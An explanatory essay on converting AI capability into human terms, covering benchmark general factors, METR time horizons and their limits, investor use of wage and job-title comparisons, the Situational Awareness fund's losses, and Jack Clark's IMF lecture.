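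Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor appeared to reflect model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in that study from 0.64 to 0.48, about the human figure. Models do improve in all areas as they get newer and larger, and in that respect their progress resembles growing up.

Researchers disagree about how many other factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three among 29 models, but Zhu cites a later study of 60 models that found eight. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a creativity factor among 83 models that remained after controlling for performance on letter analogies. But one analogy test measures general ability imperfectly, so much of what remained could still be general ability.

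Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the general factor. There may be one deep ability that improves everything, or companies may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The next pattern in Epoch's data, after the general factor, was that some models were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models fitted this pattern best, which matches the company's focus on agentic coding. Epoch treats this as weak evidence that companies have to work on abilities separately. If so, a high general score is little evidence of an ability that nobody has tried to improve.

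In any case, a general factor among models doesn't justify giving them human ages. Three models could have verbal ages of 14, 15 and 16 and spatial ages of 3, 4 and 5, respectively. The two abilities would be perfectly correlated, so either one would predict the other exactly. But an average sixteen-year-old is sixteen in both, so using the human pattern to predict the models' spatial ages from their verbal ages would overestimate each by 11 years.

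### Judging a conversion by what it predicts

Defenders of human ages can point out that every capability index involves choices about units and weights. This is a fair answer to the objections about units and weights, but not to the one about meaning. Nobody claims that a model with 150 points on Epoch's index resembles a particular kind of person. Epoch AI calls a score by itself "an abstract number" and converts it into expected results on individual benchmarks. A human age suggests many more predictions, including some about abilities that nobody has tested.

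Researchers can check those predictions by hiding one result and predicting it from the others. Zhu used each model's other benchmark scores to predict its results on four tests of professional work and tool use. Using three factors instead of one explained only about an additional 4% of the variation in scores, and with some statistical methods one factor predicted better. A single number therefore works nearly as well as several for comparing models with each other.

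A similar test would work for human ages. A researcher could take a model's verbal age and predict that the model will do as well on block puzzles as children of that age. The researcher could also predict its score from how other models with similar verbal scores did on the same puzzles. If the second prediction is usually closer to the model's actual score, the human age describes the result of the verbal test but is a poor guide to anything else.

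Judging ages by how well they predict answers the objection about meaning most directly. It also helps with averaging, because it gives a reason to prefer the weights that best predict the work a model will do. It helps with the objection about units only when choosing a unit for forecasts. In the example at the start, the forecast in points came true and the forecast in ages didn't, which is a good reason to forecast in points but doesn't show that 20 points always represent the same amount of ability.

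Narrow ages have the best chance of passing such a test. If a model has a reading age of nine, it should understand new texts about as well as nine-year-olds do and have trouble with the same passages. A publisher could then use the model to check whether a book suits nine-year-olds, even if a year of reading age isn't a fixed amount of ability and the model is very bad at block puzzles.

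## Is the length of a task a better human measure than age?

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work instead of years of age. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its chart of rising horizons now influences researchers and investors. METR expects a model with a two-hour time horizon to succeed about half the time on tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person two hours.

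### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program checks each result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a collection of 228 tasks with about four human attempts at each. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the result is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

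AI models then get the same instructions and attempt each task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's results give α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The left side is ln(1) = 0 at 50% success and ln(4) ≈ 1.39 at 80%.

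50% horizon: log₂(t) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, so t = 128 minutes

80% horizon: log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 = 4.7, so t = 26 minutes

The model's horizon is therefore about two hours or less than half an hour, depending on how reliable the model has to be. On the same curve, its chance of completing an eight-hour task is 24%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's original paper had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year.

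METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon because it covers models whose horizons range from seconds to many hours.

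### Hours compared with years

Unlike mental age, a time horizon has no adult ceiling, since a 35-hour task is longer than a 30-hour one. It also has an advantage over years of experience because it depends only on which tasks a model can complete, not on how much training the model needed.

Measuring very long tasks is expensive, though. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so four people attempting one month-long task would need 668 hours in total. For tasks without valid timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%. In a January list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the longer tasks had no human timings. If the experts consistently misjudge how long these tasks take, METR could also misjudge how much progress has accelerated.

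A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons have grown rapidly, but some of the early doublings may have been easy.

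### Whose hours?

Suppose an online shop charges customers in Norway the wrong tax. The developer who wrote the billing code knows where the tax rates are and which monthly report depends on them, so she fixes the problem in an hour. A newcomer spends two hours getting the software to run and three finding the right file. The fix takes another hour and breaks the monthly report, which takes two hours to repair. The same task has taken the newcomer a full working day.

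A model that succeeds on half of such tasks has a one-hour horizon if we time the developer and an eight-hour horizon if we time the newcomer. METR's figures are closer to the newcomer's because the people it times don't know the project, though they have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. If people who knew the project were eight times as fast, as in the example, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to about three and a half hours. The difference would be much smaller for a self-contained puzzle, which requires little prior knowledge.

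Time horizons also depend on which attempts are counted. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably take that person longer, but METR leaves the attempt out because people often fail for unrelated reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

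Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If everyone METR hired took twice as long, horizons of one, two and four hours would become two, four and eight, and would still double at the same rate. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

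### What a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for 27 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's agent-workdays can't be compared with a time horizon because they count the agents' running time. In October 2026, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

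A manager also can't safely hand over every task shorter than 27 hours, because a model fails half of the tasks at its horizon, and trying again often won't help. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some work is only worth automating if at least 98% of attempts succeed, but METR can't measure horizons at a 99% success rate because that would take about 300 varied tasks in every range of lengths.

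A long horizon doesn't make a model senior either. People who run long projects have to decide what is worth doing, notice when a plan is failing and persuade colleagues to change it. Most of METR's tasks have a fixed goal and a clear test of success. The models did worse on the work requiring judgement that METR also included in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

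A model's time horizon varies between fields as much as its cognitive age varies between abilities. METR's January list gave similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

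AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on their employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

Naam also compared the internal figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour estimate came from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, not from a METR measurement, so any error in that conversion also affects the ratios.

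OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. In October they succeeded on 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

We can roughly calculate the horizon inside OpenAI from these success rates. We treat each range of task lengths as its geometric mean, so two to four hours counts as 2.8 hours and four to eight as 5.7. In October, the odds of success were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer ones. Doubling the length of a task thus multiplied the odds by about 0.63. Extending this pattern to shorter tasks gives the horizons in the last two rows.

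| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It had hardly grown since March, which supports Naam's claim that reliability has improved slowly. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. At 50%, METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, a much smaller gap than at 80%.

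The 80% figures are also less certain, because they are extrapolated from tasks of at least two hours down to tasks of a few minutes. METR's 80% horizons have a similar weakness, because its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very long tasks can change the estimate for short ones. METR still found similar trends at 50% and 80%. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post, disagreed, pointing out that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly.

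### Where the gap could come from

Naam's main explanation is that real work is messier than a benchmark. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and companies can train models on that kind of task too. METR's own findings support this. The agents it tested did worse on messy tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. For example, a program may pass every automatic test but be so hard to read that a colleague has to rewrite it.

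The two sets of hours may also be for people who know the work to different degrees. OpenAI's tasks come from its researchers' daily work, so the estimated times may be for someone who already knows the project. If a newcomer would take eight times as long, as with the tax problem, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would become almost 18 hours on METR's scale, and most of the gap at 50% would disappear. Timing a few outside engineers on OpenAI's tasks would show how large this effect is.

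Naam's essay also responds to three objections, including that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The claim about Anthropic is hard to check because the company hasn't published comparable data. It reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision. A model could lead a task without finishing it alone, so we can't calculate a horizon from that share.

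The third objection is that some tasks are impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80% success. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a mistake, or to analyse a file that no longer exists. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks (0.80/0.85) to succeed on 80% of all tasks. For the model in the first example, this would cut the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to about 5, but the 50% horizon only from 128 minutes to 85. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. METR times only successful human attempts, so most of its tasks are known to be possible.

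OpenAI's averages also depend on which tasks its researchers delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of inference coding (writing the software that runs finished models). If tasks were split evenly between the two, the average would be 52%. If checks rose to 70% of the tasks, the average would be 63% without any agent improving. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate.

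Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to AI, and METR gives the same warning. But the essay's title goes too far. METR's chart shows progress on a certain kind of technical task, and OpenAI's lower success rates on its own work don't contradict that. Those rates are a bigger problem for forecasts that use the chart to predict when AI will do a researcher's whole job.

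### Which unit answers which question?

A time horizon is the best of these units for comparing models over several years on technical work that a computer can check. Horizons have grown over that period by far more than the uncertainty about who was timed. A time horizon doesn't measure whether a model understands a story as well as an eight-year-old does. A primary school that wants to know that needs a reading age based on children who took the same test. Years of experience are useful for judging how efficiently a system learns.

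An employer deciding what to delegate to a model needs to know how often it succeeds at that employer's own work. The employer could time its staff on fifty typical tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and have a colleague judge all the work without knowing who produced it. The employer would learn which kinds of task the model can handle and how much checking its work needs. To find out whether the model could also take over a senior employee's job, the employer would have to let the model choose some of the tasks.

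## How do investors and the public use these comparisons?

Employers can try a model on their own work, but investors have to judge an AI company from outside. Career-stage comparisons give investors a quick way to estimate the company's market. If a model works like a junior analyst, and junior analysts' wages are known, then the total of those wages looks like the size of the market.

### From a job title to a market

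Suppose one million junior analysts each earn $100,000 a year. Also suppose that a model can do 40% of their tasks, and its maker charges a tenth of what the analysts are paid for that work.

Wage bill: 1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

Work the model can do: 40% × $100 billion = $40 billion

Revenue: 10% × $40 billion = $4 billion

The wage bill is the most impressive of these numbers, but the AI company can hope to receive only 4% of it. Using the wage bill assumes that the model does the job the title describes. The 40% step assumes that employers can separate those tasks from the rest of the job, and that the tasks account for 40% of the pay. If employers mainly pay analysts to judge which companies deserve attention, 40% of the tasks may be worth much less than 40% of the wage. The last step assumes that every employer buys the model and that rival companies don't push the price below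 a tenth of the wage.

Small changes to these assumptions add up quickly.

| | Cautious | Example | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks the model can do | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of employers who buy it | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Price as a share of the wage | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Yearly revenue | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | $30 billion |

The optimistic figure is 60 times the cautious one, although both start from the same model, job title and wage. Even the optimistic figure isn't an upper limit, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If companies ordered ten times as much analysis at a tenth of the price, revenue would be $40 billion instead of $4 billion.

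The choice of job title matters just as much. If senior analysts earn twice as much as juniors and are equally numerous, calling the model "senior" instead of "junior" doubles the estimated market without any new test result. Wages are also an imperfect measure of ability, since years of experience predict performance only weakly.

Employers also have to count the cost of checking the model's work. In the example, the model does $40,000 worth of each analyst's work for $4,000. If checking and correcting that work takes a quarter of the time the model saves, it costs another $10,000, more than twice the price of the model.

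### An investor's memo, with help from Claude

Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, published a memo called *AI Hurtles Ahead* in February 2026. It quotes at length from a tutorial on AI that he had requested from Anthropic's model Claude, and the memo's wage argument comes from Claude. Claude wrote that if it could produce the work of "a $200,000-a-year research associate", it wouldn't matter to the person paying whether it was really thinking. A tool that makes an analyst 20% faster is worth perhaps 20% of the salary, it wrote, but one that does the whole job on certain tasks is worth "the analyst's entire compensation for those tasks". It put the market at $50 billion for tools that assist workers and several trillion dollars for tools that replace them.

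The analyst's full pay is the most an employer would spend on the tool if there were no cheaper way to get the work done, not a forecast of the tool's price. A pocket calculator does sums that once took a clerk hours, but it costs far less than a clerk's wages.

Claude's estimate for software omits the same step. Claude wrote that if its coding tool took over 30–50% of structured, pattern-based work, $150–250 billion a year in labour value would be "migrating to AI compute". Both ends of that range imply total wages of $500 billion for such work. If AI companies charged a tenth of the wage, they would receive only $15–25 billion, and the rest would go to employers as savings or to customers as lower prices.

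Marks was relying on a product to explain how valuable such products could become, and his advisers had helped him write prompts tailored to his interests. But he noticed that Claude had argued that the technology was real and demand was growing without addressing whether AI investments were reasonably priced, an important omission that Claude acknowledged. Marks thought AI's potential was more likely underestimated than overestimated, but he didn't conclude that the investments were cheap or even fairly priced. He advised investors to take a moderate position.

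He also made his own developmental comparison, writing that a baby isn't born able to reason but learns to do so from its surroundings, and that "An AI model is the same." The comparison helped him stop thinking of a model as a search engine, but it doesn't show how much the model's work is worth.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the wage argument to computer chips, in reasoning that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised in his newsletter. Patel argued that if a single high-end AI chip could run a human-level software engineer, the chip should rent for what the market pays such an engineer. At $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year, that would be $50 an hour. He concluded that computing power will become more expensive as models improve. The argument works while chips are scarce, but if manufacturers could make enough of them, competition would bring the rent down towards the cost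 of making and running a chip.

### Wall Street and the METR chart

Investors also pay close attention to METR's chart of time horizons. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star, describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. It says the joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market may be only "a slight exaggeration". It also reports that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, a possibility the chart doesn't measure.

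The same month, the hosts of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast interviewed two METR staff members for the episode *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One host said that "a lot of investment decisions" were being based on METR's charts. Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, about double the previous record. One of the hosts admitted to first misreading this as how long the model could work alone. Many investors probably make the same mistake, since even a financial journalist who covers AI did.

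An investor can easily convert a task's length into money. At $100 an hour, a 12-hour task represents $1,200 of labour. But a time horizon doesn't show how many such tasks companies have or what they would pay for a result they still have to check. METR's president, Chris Painter, said the organisation doesn't engage much with the investment side of its work. METR created its time-horizon chart to help judge when AI systems might become capable enough to escape human control.

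### The Situational Awareness fund

The most famous investor to use these comparisons is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who came up with the ladder from preschooler to PhD. A month after publishing his *Situational Awareness* essays in June 2024, he started a hedge fund of the same name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, puts its early backing at about $225 million. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund* (2025) described the fund as an expression of faith in artificial general intelligence (AGI). One investor said Aschenbrenner had stressed how much AGI would affect the world economy.

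The fund mostly bought shares in companies that supply AI developers, such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the data centre operator CoreWeave. It also held a private stake in Anthropic. According to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026), the fund bet that shares in software companies such as Adobe would fall.

This worked very well for a while. The fund reported a return of 439% for the first half of 2026, and *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that its assets peaked at $45 billion in July. Estimates of its size vary a lot. Faber put it at $24 billion at the end of that month, and some of the difference may come from whether the estimates include shares bought with borrowed money.

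On 24 July, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fall in technology shares was a buying opportunity, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). Within a week, his hedge fund had sold most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, and its assets were down to around $10 billion.

Borrowing had turned a bad month into a near-collapse. Stanciuc puts the fund's leverage at roughly four to one. If that means every dollar of investors' money controlled four dollars of shares, a 17% fall in those shares would lose investors 68% of their money, and a 25% fall would lose them all of it. Four of the fund's largest known holdings fell by more than 35% that month. As share prices dropped, the banks demanded more cash as security for their loans, and the fund had to sell holdings to raise it. The fund survived partly because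 it hadn't borrowed against everything it owned. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel bought only the shares financed with borrowed money.

Later reports gave two figures that seem to contradict each other. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* put the third-quarter loss at 65%, but the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Both can be true:

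$100 in January → $539 at the end of June → $539 × 0.35 = $189 at the end of September

Someone who had invested $100 at the end of June would have had $35 left. Investors in the same fund did very well or very badly depending on when they joined, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from its returns.

### Why the fund doesn't test the ladder

Faber called the turmoil a potentially significant test of Aschenbrenner's investment thesis. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* disagreed, because the expansion of data centres and chip production that Aschenbrenner had predicted was taking place. Investors had started to doubt whether the spending would pay off, and leverage forced the fund to sell just before some of the shares recovered. The second view is more convincing, but both concern demand for chips and data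 centres, so neither directly tests the claim that models progress from high schooler to expert.

For the fund to profit from the ladder, models have to improve on schedule, and their developers have to buy more equipment as a result. Share prices must not already reflect this, and the fund has to be able to hold its shares until other investors agree. The last condition failed in July. Zuckerman and colleagues attribute the falling prices to worries about heavy spending and higher borrowing costs. The models hadn't got worse, and new ones scored much higher on the picture test BabyVision that same month.

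The gains in chip makers' shares don't confirm the ladder either. The shares can rise if enough companies believe in the ladder and order chips, even if the belief is false. They can also rise because today's models, whatever age one gives them, have many paying customers.

The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness blamed the size of the bets. According to The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*, he joked that "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula calculates what share of one's money to stake on a favourable bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. For a bet that doubles the stake with a probability p and otherwise loses it, the share is

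f = 2p − 1

Someone with a 60% chance of winning each bet should stake 20% of their money each time, which grows it by about 2% per bet on average over many bets. If they stake 50% instead, they lose about 3% per bet over the long run, even though the odds favour them. Good forecasters can therefore still go broke by staking too much, and luck can make bad ones rich.

Checking the essays' predictions is a much more direct test. The forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* did this in mid-2026. It rated the forecast that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 as still open, and found that AI revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year the essays had outlined.

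Aschenbrenner kept his view of AI progress after the losses. In a letter to investors dated 24 November, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). The fund no longer borrows or bets on price falls. Two years earlier he had built a fund around the companies that supply AI developers, but he now expects Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose value. An investor can thus keep the same belief about how fast models improve while changing his mind about which suppliers will profit from the improvement.

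### More code, fewer results

Looking at what people produce with AI is a better way to check the wage argument. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. An investor who values coding tools by how much code people write with them would expect a far bigger effect than one who counts finished programs, and both might be disappointed by how few people use those programs.

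The first two figures can fit together if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 36% of the time behind a release, while planning, testing and review take the other 64% and get no faster. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the time per release falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

and the number of releases rises by a factor of 1/0.77 = 1.3. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. Real projects are more complicated, and some of the extra code may improve quality without adding releases. But the calculation shows why a model that writes code faster than any human engineer doesn't automatically replace the engineer's whole wage.

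People's own impressions of how much AI helps can be badly wrong. The New York Times article describes a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, in which developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster but were actually 19% slower. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster. The original result is still a good reason to be sceptical when a manager says that a model "works like a good junior" and nobody has measured how much the model helps.

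### What happens to real juniors?

If AI models do the work of juniors, employers should need fewer juniors, and there is some evidence of this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing.

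This is what one would expect if AI could replace beginners more easily than experienced workers. The economists accounted for changes that affected a whole company, such as a bad year, but some other explanations are harder to rule out. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer beginners afterwards. An executive who believes that a model is as good as a junior may also stop hiring juniors before anyone has checked, in which case the comparison would help cause the fall in hiring that seems to confirm it.

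Pay had hardly changed, even for the youngest workers. Employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than cutting pay. An investor who looked only at salaries would therefore see no effect of AI, even though the total wage bill for juniors was already shrinking.

### Forty years of experience in a lecture to the IMF

Comparisons with human careers also reach people who make economic policy. On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark lectured to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the text published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he began by listing his credentials: he was a human being, there was one of him, and it had taken him "almost 40 years to build the experience to give this speech". He later asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself, and to create new ones instantly.

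Clark's point was about supply. Training a new group of researchers takes 10 to 15 years, whereas a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has the computing power. This is true however one rates the model's ability, and it is probably the most useful thing an economist could learn from the comparison. Although the forty years are an age as well as an amount of experience, Clark didn't claim that any model is equivalent to a forty-year-old.

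The comparison becomes less reliable when copies of a model are counted as people. Clark imagined the world's 10 million scientists directing a billion virtual ones, or 100 each. If every virtual scientist needed only ten minutes of supervision a day, each human scientist would spend almost 17 hours a day supervising. Clark acknowledged that the world has too few scientists to oversee the work and too few laboratories to carry out the experiments, and he urged governments to build more laboratories and robots. To decide how many, governments would need to know how many worthwhile experiments the models can propose, which years of experience don't measure.

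The lecture's most striking number was a US economy of $44 trillion in 2030, which depends on models doing a broad range of tasks on their own and businesses adopting them quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) treated the wider benefits as uncertain and cited an IMF staff note saying that infrastructure and adoption would affect the gains.

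A more dramatic Chinese report, 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), put the $44 trillion in its headline and attributed the growth to the "unlimited copying" of human cognition and experience. Clark, however, had said that the number of copies depends on computing capacity, and his remark about copying himself was a thought experiment. The article did explain, midway through, that $44 trillion was the most extreme of three scenarios. The mildest put the economy at $34.1 trillion, compared with $33.5 trillion without the extra effect of AI.

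Something similar happens with "PhD-level". When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the BBC's headline put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to the company. The coverage also included its reporter's more modest impression of the model. But people can repeat the label more easily than the qualifications.

### Do human labels change how people treat AI?

Experiments suggest that a label can affect people's judgement of a system even when its behaviour stays the same. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 people work with what they thought was an AI assistant. A hidden human wrote the replies without knowing how the researchers had described the assistant. Some descriptions suggested high competence, like a trained professional's, and others low competence, like a toddler's.

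In one experiment, people rated an AI assistant better when its description had led them to expect less. But in a separate study, people were more interested in trying a system that sounded highly competent. A company therefore has a reason to advertise a "PhD-level expert" even if some customers are disappointed. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who use chatbots every day may rely less on a description.

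Human-like features can also affect trust and blame. In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator. Some had a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice, while others had one that drove the same way but lacked these features. People trusted the human-like car more, and they blamed it less than the plain self-driving car after an accident that another driver had caused. The study didn't test job titles, so it doesn't show how people react when a company calls its software an intern. But it raises the possibility that people will forgive an "AI intern" for a beginner's mistake when they should ask why the company gave it access to the customer database.

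Painter defended human comparisons on the podcast, saying that a score of 70% on a new benchmark is hard to interpret and that a measure in human working time might be more intuitive for both safety and business. He has a point, because people who get only a percentage will still form some impression of the model, probably from the last chatbot they tried. "About as good as a new graduate at this kind of work" at least gives them a relevant comparison. The host's mistake about the twelve hours shows that people can still misread an intuitive measure, although METR needed only one sentence to correct the mistake.

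Clark's lecture includes a good example of a human comparison that uses neither an age nor a job title. Physicists had collected 50 unpublished problems to test AI models, and one of the physicists, Suvrat Raju, wrote that he didn't know anyone who could solve a significant fraction of them without AI. GPT-6 Astra eventually solved 49, after it disputed some of the experts' answers and the experts found mistakes in their own calculations. A central banker who has never studied physics can understand this comparison, and would learn much more from it than from a score of 98% or a claim that the model had reached PhD level.
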